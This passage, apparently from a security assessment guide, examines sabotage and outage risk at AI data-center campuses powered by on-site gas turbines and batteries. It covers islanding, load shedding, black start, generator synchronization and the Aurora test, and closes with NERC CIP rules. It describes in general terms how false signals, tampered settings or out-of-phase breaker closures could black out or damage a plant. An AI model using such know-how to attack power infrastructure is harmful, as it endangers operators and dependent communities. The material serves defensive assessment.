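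An operator also needs a fallback for days when the battery is out of service. One option is to pause training and run only inference (answering users' requests). Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) states that inference does not create power patterns similar to those of training. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues are less confident, because the largest inference systems now link many machines and behave a little more like training. The operator should therefore measure its own inference load before relying on this fallback.

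Engineers can also check a training job before running it. The method in *Profile Screening and Frequency-Secure Operating Limit Derivation for Data Center Microgrids* starts with how the generators' frequency responds to a single step in load. It then adds up the responses to each successive step in a planned job and flags the intervals that would exceed a safe limit. An operator could use it to list the jobs that may run with the battery and the smaller set that may run when the battery is unavailable.

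The backstop needs its own entry in the controller table. It can slow or disconnect the whole campus, so false measurements could make it cause the outage it is meant to prevent. Requiring separate sensors to agree before it disconnects anything would reduce that risk.

### Planned separation

Operators may deliberately disconnect a campus from the grid, for example before a storm or utility maintenance. They then have time to prepare, and good preparation removes most of the danger.

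The plant controller first starts enough generators to carry the campus, with some capacity to spare. It then adjusts their output until very little power flows through the grid connection, so that opening the breaker changes almost nothing. At least one generator or grid-forming battery must take over setting the frequency, and protection relays need settings suited to running without the grid. The breaker should open only after these steps are complete. Staff should then confirm that frequency and voltage are steady before they allow any large change in computing load.

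A separation command sent without this preparation could leave the campus short of power. The plant controller should keep the breaker closed until it has confirmed the spare capacity, the battery's charge and the state of the protection relays. Planned separations can also require final approval from someone on site, so that a remote intruder could not complete one alone. The delay this adds does little harm.

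Operators can easily overlook the battery's charge because the battery has several uses. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues note that energy used to help the utility during high demand is no longer available for an outage. Smoothing power swings requires a battery that is neither full nor empty, so that it can absorb and release power. The operator should reserve part of the charge for separation from the grid, and the energy management software should not be able to use that reserve for anything else.

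### Sudden separation

A campus can also lose grid power without warning. In July 2024, a failed surge arrester on a transmission line in Virginia caused a series of brief voltage dips, and about 1,500 megawatts of data center load at around 60 sites switched to on-site power. The sites' own equipment, rather than the utility, disconnected them from the grid. It was designed to do this to protect the computers.

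This happens because of the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of batteries that takes over almost instantly when the incoming voltage dips. The batteries typically last about five minutes, and after several dips in a row the UPS may stay off the grid and hand over to backup generators. Tampering with equipment outside the campus could trigger the same switch, so the assessor should treat a disturbance on the utility's network, as well as a false command on site, as a possible cause of islanding.

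When the campus separates from the grid, the immediate effect depends on whether it was importing or exporting power. If it was importing, demand suddenly exceeds what its generators are producing, and the frequency falls. If it was exporting, the generators are producing too much and speed up. Batteries have to supply or absorb the difference until the turbines adjust. In a simulation of a sudden separation by Ghosh and colleagues, a 300-megawatt campus with a large grid-forming battery and two small turbines had disturbances lasting milliseconds and then settled quickly. That result depends on the battery being charged and in the right mode.

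A cold turbine is little help, because a five-minute UPS could run out before the turbine reaches full output. The campus needs spare capacity that is already running, or enough battery energy to cover the start with a margin for a failed first attempt.

### Load shedding

If the island still has too little power, it must quickly disconnect some demand, which engineers call load shedding. A grid can spread the cuts among millions of customers and draw power from neighbouring grids. When Spain and Portugal lost 2.2 gigawatts of generation in April 2025, however, their links to the rest of Europe were too weak to help and the system collapsed within 27 seconds, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. A campus running alone has no neighbouring grid to draw on, and its automatic equipment must disconnect demand before a person could react.

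When power runs short, the campus should disconnect computing before control power, turbine oil pumps, fire protection and the cooling needed to prevent damage, because it needs these to stay safe and recover. Someone who could change the list that sets this order might turn a partial shortage into a full blackout, so the operator should keep an approved copy offline and regularly compare the live version with it.

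During AI training, it is hard to predict how far demand will fall when the controller cuts power to some of the racks. Choukse and colleagues explain that a training job cannot start its next step until every processor has finished the current one. If the controller cut power to a tenth of the racks, the rest might therefore stop and wait. Demand could then fall far more than intended, leaving the campus with too much generation instead of too little.

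Slowing every processor in a job by the same amount should be safer than disconnecting a few racks. If that isn't enough, the controller can stop a whole job whose power use it knows. The processors' minimum-power settings would also help, because idle chips would keep drawing power briefly and then reduce it gradually. The operator should test the scheme with real training jobs, since a test with steady electrical loads would not reveal the problem.

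### Restarting from a blackout

After a complete shutdown, an off-grid campus has to restart without outside electricity, which is called a black start. Its turbines need electricity for their controls, pumps and starters before they can produce any. A grid-connected data center can usually wait for the utility to restore power.

The first power normally comes from a small diesel generator or a battery. A battery can do this alone only if it is grid-forming, because a grid-following battery needs an existing voltage to follow. The battery also needs enough charge, and its controls must still have power. The operator should keep the starting energy and the control power in reserve and test them on a schedule.

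Staff then restore power to the campus in stages. They bring up one section of the power network, start a turbine, connect it, and add cooling and other essential equipment. They restart computing last, in small blocks, because a large block could stall the few generators running. Training jobs should not restart automatically when the racks regain power.

Black start also requires an exception to the safety rule that a breaker closes only when the supplies on its two sides match, because one side may have no voltage. The relay therefore needs separate logic that allows a breaker to close onto a dead section. That logic must distinguish a dead section from a live one that appears dead because a sensor has failed or a fuse has blown. Staff should confirm on site that the section is dead before the first closure, particularly if they suspect that an intruder caused the blackout.

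### Reconnecting to the grid

Electricity from a generator rises and falls in a repeating wave. Before a breaker joins two live systems, their waves must have the same height (voltage) and rate of repetition (frequency), and must peak at the same moment (be in phase). The three wires that carry the power must also be in the same order on both sides.

If the breaker closes when the waves are out of phase, the stronger system forces the generator into phase almost instantly. *Practices for Generator Synchronizing Systems* (2024), a report by the PSRC committee of the engineering body IEEE, explains that this can damage shafts, bearings, turbine blades and transformers. Manufacturers brace a generator's windings to survive a short circuit at its terminals, but a badly mistimed closure can produce more current than that, a fifth more in one worked example.

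These accidents happen without any attacker. IEEE PSRC notes a growing number of reports of generators and transformers damaged in this way. Its members know of one transformer that developed a fault after a badly mistimed closure and was destroyed by a second mistimed closure. Some closures go unnoticed because they cause no obvious failure, but the damage accumulates. A campus should therefore record the voltage and current every time a generator connects, and an engineer should review any closure that was rougher than usual.

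Most plants use an automatic synchronizer, which adjusts the generator and closes the breaker at the right moment. A separate synchronism-check relay measures both sides of the breaker and blocks the closure if they do not match. To reconnect an islanded campus, the plant controller has to adjust the frequency and voltage of the whole island. The synchronism-check relay then belongs on the breaker that joins the campus to the grid.

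Trailer-mounted turbines need extra care because crews who move and reconnect them could reverse the order of the three phase wires by mistake. IEEE PSRC notes that this order does not normally change once a generator is installed, except with portable generators. Even disconnecting two sensor wires can introduce an error that a routine inspection would miss. The reliable test is to supply both sides of the breaker from the same source and confirm that the instruments show a match. The crew should repeat this test whenever anyone disturbs the synchronizing circuit.

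Modern synchronism-check relays are programmable, and a wrong correction setting could make mismatched supplies appear to match. Some designs also send the permission to close over a data network, which saves a lot of copper wire. Wiring the relay's contact directly into the breaker's closing circuit is more secure, because a false network message could not then bypass the relay.

### What the Aurora test showed

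In 2007 researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research center, showed that someone could cause this damage deliberately. Several times, they opened the breaker between a generator and the grid, then closed it while the two were out of step. The stress eventually damaged the generator, according to EPRI, an electricity research institute. CNN broadcast a video of the test, which became known as Aurora.

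The Aurora test proved that commands to a breaker can wreck a generator, but engineers still disagree about how much protection was active during the test. Power Magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don't) About the AURORA Vulnerability* states that nobody had disabled the synchronism-check relays. Control Global's *Misconceptions about Aurora* also rejects the claim that the laboratory rigged the test, and adds that independent consultants had set up the protection to industry standards. IEEE PSRC, however, writes that an attacker would need to bypass or disable the normal synchronizing logic.

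The accounts may be compatible. A synchronism-check relay protects only the breaker it controls, so every relay in a plant can be working while a breaker without one has no check. The public descriptions of the test are too brief to confirm that this happened. Either way, a check on the generator's own breaker is not enough if other breakers can also connect the campus to the grid.

Several conditions limit how far Aurora applies to an AI campus. An attacker needs access to the breaker's controls, on site or remotely, and a way past the synchronizing safeguards. The generator must also be running and able to connect to another live system. Zeller (2011), in *Myth or Reality*, concludes that a generator which runs only when disconnected from the grid has little Aurora risk. That conclusion applies to the backup generators at many grid-supplied data centers, and it removes much of the risk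 at a permanently off-grid campus.

The turbines at an off-grid campus connect to one another, so a turbine that joins the others out of step could still be damaged. Each turbine's breaker therefore needs a synchronism check even if the campus never connects to a utility. This risk is greatest at a campus that regularly separates from the grid and reconnects, and it increases when an off-grid site gets a grid connection. The site's inventory should include the synchronizing controls from the day the breaker for that connection arrives.

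Zeller works for Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, which makes protection relays, so he has a commercial interest in the remedy, but his main recommendations are ordinary engineering practice. Every breaker that could join two live systems should have a synchronism check that covers all closing commands, including those from a manual switch. A delay before a breaker can close again gives other protection time to act. A second relay, in a separate location with a different password and no communications link, can block a closure even if an intruder controls the main relay.

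The utility may own some of the breakers. Zeller notes that protection is harder when the utility and the generator have different owners, because the plant may not know whether the utility's breaker is open or closed. The two companies should agree on who checks each breaker and how the plant will learn its position. A single hard-wired signal can carry the position without a general data connection.

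Another option is dedicated hardware. *Method for protecting an electric generator*, a patent from Battelle Energy Alliance, which runs the Idaho laboratory, describes a device that isolates a generator when it is out of phase with a reference signal. Relay makers sell products with a similar purpose. Power Magazine reported in about 2013 that these cost less than a few thousand dollars each, but that only two utilities had programs to install them. The article's writers were participating in or supporting those programs, so they had a reason to stress the danger. Even so, the price is tiny compared with a turbine's. A campus that reconnects to the grid should fit such a device unless a protection engineer can show that existing relays do the same job.

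### Fault current and protection settings

Turbines and engines can supply five to ten times their rated current into a short circuit, according to Holbrook and colleagues. Batteries supply only about 1.2 to 2 times, because their inverters limit the current to protect their electronics.

Applying those multiples to four of the plants that Ghosh and colleagues simulated shows how much the mix matters. The figures are rough because they treat megavolt-amperes as megawatts and ignore cables and transformers, which would reduce the current.

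| On-site supply for a 300-megawatt campus | Approximate fault current, compared with the campus's full-load current |
|---|---|
| Ten 40 MVA turbines | 7 to 13 times |
| Four 40 MVA turbines and a 200 MVA battery | 3.5 to 7 times |
| Two 40 MVA turbines and a 300 MVA battery | 2.5 to 5 times |
| A 350 MVA battery alone | 1.4 to 2.3 times |

A relay can easily distinguish a short circuit from heavy demand in the all-turbine plant. In the all-battery plant, however, a fault may draw little more current than the computers do on a busy day. A relay set for the grid's large fault currents might not operate at all, and the fault would keep burning equipment. Setting the relay low enough to detect faults when the campus runs alone might cause it to disconnect healthy circuits when the campus is back on the grid.

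Many of the relays therefore need different settings for different operating states. The state is usually signalled by the position of the grid breaker. If that signal is wrong, every relay that relies on it could switch to unsuitable settings at once, a common-cause failure. The position should come from at least two separate contacts, wired directly where possible. If the contacts indicate different positions, the relays should raise an alarm and stay on settings that engineers have already shown to be acceptable in either state.

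Some kinds of protection depend less on the size of the fault current. Differential protection, for example, compares the current entering a piece of equipment with the current leaving it, and a difference indicates a fault inside. It works well with batteries, although it needs more sensors and sometimes a communication link between relays.

Operators can also add a synchronous condenser, a large spinning machine that burns no fuel and supplies both inertia and fault current. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate a cost of $10–20 million for a one-gigawatt data center. The condenser has its own controllers, but a software change can't remove its inertia, because that comes from the rotor's mass.

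Engineers differ over how well batteries can replace spinning machines. Chaaban and colleagues argue that inertia imitated by software is not a direct substitute for physical inertia, though their employer sells turbines. O'Neil (2026) reports in *With Inverters, an Island Adapts to Changing Physics of Power Grids* that batteries and inverters gave the grid on the Hawaiian island of Kauai as much strength as spinning machines and helped to stop dangerous oscillations. This is good evidence that inverters can steady a real isolated grid, but it doesn't settle the question for an AI campus, whose demand swings much faster than a community's. Steadying the voltage also does not raise the limit on an inverter's fault current.

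The right protection settings also change as a campus grows. Ghosh and colleagues expect developers to retire some of the turbines once the grid connection arrives. The campus then has a better power supply on ordinary days but less fault current when it islands. Engineers should recalculate the settings each time the campus removes turbines or adds batteries, and test them in every state the campus can enter, including a black start with only one or two machines running.

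## Comparing the result with grid-only supply

To measure the added risk, an assessor first needs to know what can already go wrong at a campus that buys all its power from the grid.

### What a grid-only campus depends on

Power reaches a grid-only campus through transmission lines and substations that a utility controls remotely. An intruder in the utility's control system could open the breakers that feed the campus, as attackers did in 2015 to cut power to customers in Ukraine. Physical attacks have caused longer outages. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, left about 45,000 residents without power for nearly five days, according to HSToday's *Interdependency*, an article on the shared security problems of utilities and data centers. In 2013, gunfire at a substation in Metcalf, California, damaged 17 high-voltage transformers.

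The campus also has many controllers of its own, including those in its uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs), the battery systems that take over when the voltage dips. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025), from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, gives 2 to 5 megawatts as the typical size of a central UPS. A 1,000-megawatt campus would need 200 to 500 of them, not counting spares, as well as backup generators.

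An intruder could do less immediate harm with these controllers than with those of a gas plant. Stopping a backup generator doesn't cut the campus's power while the grid is working, whereas stopping a turbine that normally feeds the campus removes power at once. But tampering with backup equipment is harder to notice, because it may have no visible effect until the next test or outage.

Some new AI campuses have much less backup than this. Holbrook and colleagues report that Microsoft says the utility supply at one of its new sites is resilient enough to run its AI processors without on-site generation or UPS. The right baseline is the grid-only campus that the same company would otherwise have built, which may not have full backup.

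### The Virginia disconnections

Automatic equipment caused the voltage dips in Virginia in July 2024 by repeatedly reconnecting a failed line. The utility's protection cleared all six short circuits correctly, but data centers drawing about 1,500 megawatts disconnected from the grid.

According to NERC, most of the lasting loss, about 1,260 megawatts, came from a control scheme that counts the dips and then keeps a site on backup power until someone manually switches it back. Those sites stayed off the grid for hours.

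A larger event followed on July 22, 2026, when a mechanical failure took another Virginia line out of service and 2,970 megawatts of data centers switched to backup. The lost load raised the grid's voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and several other states, measured a net drop in demand of about 3,800 megawatts, the largest of its kind it has experienced. Because the utility had cleared the fault normally, PJM considers the data centers too sensitive.

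In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, says many sites reacted to the same dip in the same way because data center companies had reused designs from campus to campus. This was a common-cause failure without an attacker, and it happened at sites that normally took their power from the grid.

The backup systems worked for the data centers, and the events are not evidence of lost computing. They show that a fault miles away can leave a grid-only campus dependent on its backup generators for hours, when a hidden defect in the generators' controls would matter a great deal. Building a gas plant would not necessarily remove this exposure, because a grid-connected campus with its own plant may use the same UPS equipment and counting scheme.

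### Remote curtailment in Texas

Texas law gives outsiders some control over how much power a large data center uses. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which became law in 2025, requires each utility that serves a customer at transmission voltage to have a protocol for cutting that customer's power use. The protocol applies during firm load shed, the emergency cuts that a grid operator orders when supply cannot meet demand. Any equipment the protocol needs must be in place before the customer connects. The requirement covers loads connected after December 31, 2025, with exceptions for certain critical industrial and gas facilities.

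The law requires the utility to confer with the customer, as far as is feasible, to coordinate how they cut load, but it does not specify who operates the equipment or how an order reaches that equipment. At one campus the utility might be able to open a breaker remotely, while at another it might phone an operator who slows the computers. An intruder could misuse the remote breaker, and an impostor could make the phone call, so the assessor should find out which method the campus uses and how it checks that an order is genuine.

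A separate provision covers new or expanded connections of more than 75 megawatts. If a customer's backup generators can serve at least half of its demand, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, can have the utility order the customer to run them or cut its power use. ERCOT must first use nearly all the emergency services it can buy on the market. Generators count as backup only if they cannot export power, so the provision would not cover a gas plant that sells electricity to the grid.

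A data center built beside a power plant is still subject to this outside control. In July 2026 the state's Public Utility Commission approved a 260-megawatt AI data center next to a wind farm, on condition that it can shed its whole load within 30 minutes during a grid emergency. If necessary, a breaker must physically disconnect it. In Utility Dive, GridTracker co-founder Chris Talley says such a site now essentially needs full backup capacity, though he calls this an untested assumption.

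Campuses beside older power stations can lose their local supply as well. Holbrook and colleagues report that in two arrangements approved by May 2026, the data centers must reduce consumption or switch to backup on ERCOT's instruction, and the power stations must return their full output to the grid within 30 minutes. The campus would then lose the neighboring plant's power when the grid was also short of electricity.

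Since August 1, 2026, large computing loads in Texas have also had to stay connected through brief disturbances, and those that drop off could be ordered to disconnect, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*. The commission adopted connection standards for large loads in September. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the governor had paused new data center connections in August while the state audited ERCOT's queue. ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December, according to *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026). A campus that planned to use gas turbines only until it was connected to the grid may therefore depend on them for longer, and an assessor should treat it as off-grid until the connection is working.

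Curtailment belongs in the assessment of both grid-only and grid-parallel campuses, but off-grid campuses avoid it. Voluntary curtailment may become more common, because ERCOT's new process for studying connection requests includes a route for customers who agree to let the grid operator curtail them, according to Utility Dive.

### The case that on-site power lowers the risk

With a second supply, a saboteur has to disable two systems instead of one. A gas plant can also run longer than ordinary backup. Simonovich and Beato report in *Why data centres are reshaping resilience and cybersecurity for critical infrastructure* that most data centers aim for at least 12 hours of backup power. The Moore County outage lasted about ten times as long. A grid-only campus in that outage would have needed more diesel deliveries, while a gas plant could have kept running as long as its pipeline supplied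 gas.

The campus's own staff control the plant, so they can inspect a turbine, disconnect its outside links or start it by hand without waiting for a utility that must restore hospitals and homes first. If they suspect an intrusion on the grid, they may be able to disconnect the campus from the grid before it is affected.

An on-site plant also needs fewer exposed electrical assets. Transmission lines run for miles and substations often have no staff, whereas the turbines can stand behind the campus's own fence and guards. HSToday describes two more recent plots against American substations, one involving a drone carrying explosives. Police arrested the people involved before they could carry out either plot.

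The plant's need for gas reduces this advantage. One Texas developer has budgeted for a 31-mile pipeline extension, according to Holbrook and colleagues. A buried pipe is harder to shoot than a transformer, but a campus with a single pipeline still depends on a long stretch of pipe that it cannot guard. Independent gas feeds, liquefied gas stored on site, or turbines that can burn a second fuel would reduce that dependence.

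### The case that on-site power raises the risk

The new controllers are in constant use, and some can stop the main supply. An off-grid campus can have many of them. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, for example, will have more than 500 engines. A utility also has many controllers, but they are spread among many power stations that can cover for one another, while those at an off-grid campus all serve a single customer.

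More companies also need access. Holbrook and colleagues counted 22 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data center power in September 2026, up from 12 a year earlier. Specialist companies now own generators and sell the power to the data center under contract, which adds another operator between the campus and its supply.

Maintenance alone could keep contractors on site almost continuously. In an example from Caterpillar, an engine needs its first substantial overhaul after 20,000 hours, or about two and a half years of normal running. At that rate, a campus with 500 engines would average 200 overhauls a year, or about four a week. Each overhaul gives someone a legitimate reason to open an engine's cabinet or connect a laptop.

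Staff at the campus may also be new to running a power plant. Utilities have done this for decades, and many large ones have security centers staffed day and night. AI companies need people who can run a power system without help from the grid, and they are hiring during a labor shortage. Some manufacturers supply their own operating crews, which brings in expertise but also gives the manufacturer a permanent presence at the plant.

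Some companies do have real operating experience, since about 3 gigawatts of computing equipment will be running on behind-the-meter power by the end of 2026. Simonovich and Beato argue that the power plant, backup, cooling and physical access systems can each be misused, and they recommend monitoring them all together. Simonovich heads industrial cybersecurity at the turbine maker Siemens Energy, which has a commercial interest in such work, but the advice fits a campus where several suppliers each watch only their own machines.

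Both arguments can hold for the same campus. A second supply reduces the risk if a saboteur has to break into it separately, but does little good if one intrusion reaches both supplies.

### A 1,000-megawatt campus under three kinds of supply

Under grid-only supply, the 1,000-megawatt campus from the earlier examples can import its full load, and its backup generators can carry that load too. Under the other arrangements, the campus has 1,200 megawatts of on-site generation and a 600-megawatt battery that lasts two hours at full output. The battery is half the size of the gas plant, in line with Liberty Energy's average.

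The table shows how many megawatts of computing and other load must stop at once. It assumes that the battery is fully charged and can support the campus without the turbines, and that the turbines are already running if the grid fails. It leaves out diesel backup at campuses with their own gas plants.

| What fails | Grid-only | Grid-parallel, 1,000 MW import limit | Grid-parallel, 250 MW import limit | Off-grid |
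|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid supply | 0 if backup starts; otherwise 1,000 | 0 | 0 | No effect |
| All on-site generation | 0 | 0 | 150 | 400 |
| All on-site generation and the battery | 0 | 0 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Every supply | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When all on-site generation stops, the import limit holds grid supply to 250 megawatts, leaving the campus 750 megawatts short. The battery covers 600 megawatts of that shortfall, so the campus has to shed only 150. If the same intrusion disables the battery, the campus must shed all 750 megawatts at once.

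A working battery, if full, can supply the other 600 megawatts for two hours. The campus must then shed that load too, unless staff have restarted some turbines. If the battery was half full because it had been smoothing the load, they have one hour. They could instead shed 450 megawatts at the start and run the battery at 300, which would make a full battery last four hours. The best choice depends on how quickly they expect to trust the turbine controls again.

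Load shedding also has to be quick. If the computers keep drawing 1,000 megawatts, the campus may pull far more than its limit from the grid, and protection equipment could open the grid breaker. The campus would then lose the 250 megawatts it was entitled to keep.

If a bad update stops only half of the generation, 600 megawatts remain. Importing the maximum 250 megawatts from the grid leaves the campus 150 megawatts short, which the battery can cover for eight hours. Off-grid, the campus is 400 megawatts short and the battery lasts three hours. Buying from two manufacturers could therefore allow an orderly repair instead of an immediate shutdown.

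The zeros in the table depend on how the campus is running that day. A campus that normally imports all 1,000 megawatts and leaves its turbines cold would have only the battery's 600 megawatts and a few minutes of UPS power if the grid failed.

### What availability figures can show

Availability is the share of time that a supply works. Holbrook and colleagues put the average for the US grid at about 99.93%, or roughly six hours without power a year. Some developers of off-grid campuses plan for 99% or 99.9%, which means about 88 or 9 hours without power a year. They expect a grid connection to cut those hours by a factor of ten.

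Measured results from campuses with their own power are scarce. Crusoe reported 99.2% availability over seven months, or about 41 hours of downtime, for a small solar and battery microgrid in Nevada with the grid as backup. However, a 12-megawatt solar installation is weak evidence of how a gigawatt of gas turbines would perform. For the Microsoft site without on-site generation, the company says utility power can achieve 99.99% availability, or about 53 minutes of downtime a year, but this figure is not a measured result.

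COMPASS's *On-Site Power Generation Technologies Reshaping the Future of Data Centers*, from a research consortium at the University of Texas at Austin, is more favourable to on-site power. It rates reliability as low for grid-only supply, high for on-site supply and extremely high for a combination. It gives no measurements for these ratings, and the planned figures for off-grid campuses do not support rating on-site supply above grid-only supply. The paper gives 99.671% uptime, or about 29 hours of downtime a year, as the lowest of the industry's standard tiers. An off-grid campus with 99% uptime would be down about three times as long.

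The benefit of combining supplies depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose a plant works 99.9% of the time, the grid works 99.93% of the time, and either can carry the whole campus. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that both are down at a given moment is 0.001 × 0.0007, or about 22 seconds a year. The developers who expect only a tenfold improvement from the grid therefore assume much less than full independence. Import limits, failed switching and shared equipment could all explain the difference.

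None of these figures measures the risk of sabotage. They mostly reflect outages caused by worn parts, bad weather and maintenance. Someone who can stop the plant may wait until the grid connection is down for repairs, so multiplying the two failure rates would understate the risk of losing both supplies. The figures can help estimate how often the campus will already be relying on a single supply when an attack comes.

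### When one cause stops several supplies

Even a small shared cause of failure can outweigh the benefit of a second supply. If 1% of the plant's downtime comes from something that also cuts the grid supply, the campus loses both for about five minutes a year, about 14 times the 22 seconds that independent failures would produce.

The plant controller or a shared engineering workstation can create this link. Power from the grid and from the turbines may also pass through the same switchgear before it reaches the computers, and a fire there would cut off both.

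The on-site turbines and the grid can also both depend on gas from outside the campus. A cold spell like the one that hit Texas in 2021 could cut gas supplies to both the turbines and the power stations that feed the grid. A saboteur who damaged a major gas pipeline might do the same, depending on how much fuel each plant had in reserve.

It is easy to count the same battery several times. Tesla promotes one two-hour battery for load smoothing, backup, staying connected through voltage dips, and flexible grid connection. Under a flexible connection, a utility serves a customer sooner if the customer agrees to draw less power at busy times. Losing the battery could remove all four functions. In Texas, a campus that relied on the battery to stay connected might drop off the grid during the next disturbance and then face an order to disconnect, so a battery fault could also make it lose its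 grid supply.

For each pair of supplies, the assessor should list every controller, account, network, fuel source and room that both need. The list should also include people, since one contractor may have access to both the turbines and the battery. If any one item or person on the list could stop both supplies, the two count as one supply in that scenario.

### Loss of power and lasting damage

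The comparison with grid-only supply depends on whether it measures lost power or damaged equipment. HSToday notes that outages caused by cyberattacks may be quicker to repair than damage from physical attacks, which can destroy equipment that takes years to replace. The attack on the smaller Polish heat and power plant fits this pattern, since its turbine was back in service the same day. HSToday puts the upper range of delivery times for high-voltage transformers and gas turbines at two to five years.

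Both kinds of campus depend on large transformers, which grid-only supply does not protect. On-site power adds turbines to the equipment someone could sabotage, whereas damage to a single public power station would rarely affect a grid-only campus, because other stations can usually make up for the lost power. A badly timed reconnection could also do more damage at a campus with its own plant.

Lasting damage to a turbine matters less when the campus has many small turbines than when it has a few large ones. Suppose the 1,200 megawatts come from forty 30-megawatt turbines, all working. If the campus is off-grid, a saboteur would have to wreck seven turbines before supply fell below 1,000 megawatts. With a 250-megawatt import limit, it would take sixteen, and with a full-sized import limit the campus could lose all forty and still run. If an off-grid campus instead has three 400-megawatt turbines,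 losing one would leave it short.

An intruder may be able to stop forty turbines with one command to the plant controller, but would have to defeat the protection on each machine to wreck them. An intrusion is therefore more likely to cause a widespread outage than to wreck many turbines, unless the intruder can also reach the turbines' trip systems.

### Which connection types gain independence

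A grid-parallel campus gains the most if its import limit covers the full load and its plant has separate controls, because either supply can then power the computers while staff investigate the other. The plant can also keep the computers running when the utility orders the campus to stop drawing power, unless the plant has to send its output to the grid in the same emergency. But a grid-parallel campus has more controllers and outside links than a grid-only one, so shared controls would quickly erase this advantage.

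If the import limit is small, the campus gains only partial protection. In the example, the grid can keep a quarter of the campus running indefinitely, enough for cooling, control power and the most important computing. The other three quarters depend on the on-site plant and the battery, and the assessor should rate them almost as if the campus were off-grid.

An export-only connection mainly adds dependencies. It helps steady the plant's frequency but gives the campus no second source of power, and it requires controls to separate the campus from the grid safely.

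An off-grid campus no longer depends on the utility's control room or distant substations, is not subject to curtailment orders, and has no grid breaker that someone could close at the wrong moment. But its computing depends at all times on its own plant, gas supply and operators. It gains a second supply only if it has other generation with separate controls and fuel, such as diesel generators that the plant controller cannot command.

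Campuses that keep their turbines as backup once the grid connection arrives have a sabotage risk close to the grid-only baseline, and their backup supply can run much longer than a diesel tank would allow. However, the turbines' outside links may remain, and staff with daily experience of running the plant may have left.

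## Finding which security rules apply

How a campus connects to the grid largely determines which security rules cover its power plant. The main US cybersecurity rules for electricity exist to protect the grid, so a plant that serves one customer can fall outside them, no matter how large it is. If an operator describes such a plant as "compliant", the assessor should ask which rules the operator means and whether they apply.

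### Whether the plant is part of the bulk electric system

NERC's cybersecurity standards are called Critical Infrastructure Protection, or NERC CIP. They become binding once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and violations can bring fines of more than $1 million a day. They also apply in Texas, even though the state regulates most other aspects of its own grid. Regional organisations such as Texas RE and ReliabilityFirst check compliance.

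CIP covers the computers that control the bulk electric system, which is roughly the network at 100 kilovolts and above plus the larger power stations connected to it. NERC's *Bulk Electric System Definition Reference Document* (2014) includes a generator connected at that voltage if it is rated above 20 megavolt-amperes or if the whole plant is rated above 75 megavolt-amperes. A gas plant for a large campus easily exceeds the plant threshold.

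However, the definition has an exclusion, known as E2, for generators on the customer's side of the retail meter that supply the customer's own load. One condition, in NERC's *Project 2010-17 Definition of Bulk Electric System (Phase 2)*, is that they provide no more than 75 megavolt-amperes of net capacity to the grid. A 1,200-megawatt plant that exports nothing meets this condition.

The other condition, which is easier to miss, is that the campus must have standby, backup and maintenance power. It can get this from the area's grid-balancing authority, under a binding contract with another generator company, or on terms a regulator has approved. A campus that exports nothing could still fail the test if nobody has agreed to supply it when its turbines are down. If the import limit covers only part of the load, the owner should get a written ruling from the regional organisation.

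The battery may need a separate ruling. NERC (2011) explained during drafting that E2 overrides the rule that brings in ordinary generating units, but it did not mention the rule for dispersed resources (many small units that share a high-voltage connection), which might cover a large battery. NERC also registers some inverter-based equipment outside the bulk electric system, with thresholds of 20 megavolt-amperes and 60 kilovolts, according to the law firm Steptoe's *NERC Proposes Which Reliability Standards Will Initially Be Applicable to Non-BES IBRs*. Registration in that category does not automatically bring CIP duties, because CIP covers only the bulk electric system.

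The campus's own high-voltage lines can count too. NERC excludes lines that branch from a single connection point and only serve load. A campus that has two connection points or sells power over its lines needs to check the details before relying on that exclusion.

### High, medium and low impact

The owner of a plant in the bulk electric system must rate its control systems as high, medium or low impact, based on how much their loss or misuse could harm the grid. FERC (2026) approved an updated standard for these ratings, CIP-002-8, in March. It could not take effect before July 2026, and its start date also depended on the version it replaces, so the assessor should check which version is in force.

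High-impact systems are mostly in the control centers that run the grid. For a campus, the relevant threshold is 1,500 megawatts. A plant of at least that size has medium-impact systems if a shared system could disrupt 1,500 megawatts or more within 15 minutes. The owner of a 1,600-megawatt plant could keep it in the low-impact category by dividing the controls so that no shared system could disrupt that much generation. This would reduce both the owner's legal duties and the damage one bad command could do.

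A control center can meet the threshold even if no single plant does. POWER Magazine says a control center is medium impact if it operates at least 1,500 megawatts of generation in one interconnection, which is a large grid whose generators are synchronized. NERC defines a generator operator's control center as one that runs plants at two or more locations. An AI company that ran two 800-megawatt exporting plants from one control center would therefore have a medium-impact control center.

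Other bulk electric system controls are low impact by default. Owners have to identify individual systems only in the high- and medium-impact categories (ReliabilityFirst, 2024). The owner of a low-impact plant can therefore comply fully without having the list of controllers that a sabotage assessment needs.

### Vendor access since April 2026

Since April 1, 2026, the standard CIP-003-9 has required owners of low-impact systems to control vendors' remote access, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CIP low impact from the ground up*. Thompson, a compliance supervisor at the plant services company NAES, says owners need ways to identify, disable and monitor vendor connections. The assessor can ask the owner to demonstrate each one.

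The standard does not stop a vendor from changing settings or installing software, so a compliant plant could give a turbine maker full control of its machines as long as the owner can see the connection and cut it off. The vendor requirements might also not cover a route like the one used in Poland, where intruders came in through a utility's mobile network, although other rules for low-impact systems already limit unnecessary connections.

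A replacement standard, CIP-003-11, requires owners to detect malicious traffic on more than just vendor connections, authenticate remote users, and protect their passwords in transit. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) approved it in March. But NERC planned to give owners 36 months to comply, so the new duties would not be binding until about mid-2029. A campus plant that opens in 2027 could run for two years before it has to meet them.

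### New rules for large computing loads

NERC has historically registered companies for their generators and power lines, but not for running data centers. NERC (2026) acknowledged this in April while preparing an alert on computing loads, and Texas RE (2026) confirmed in August that the existing criteria still applied.

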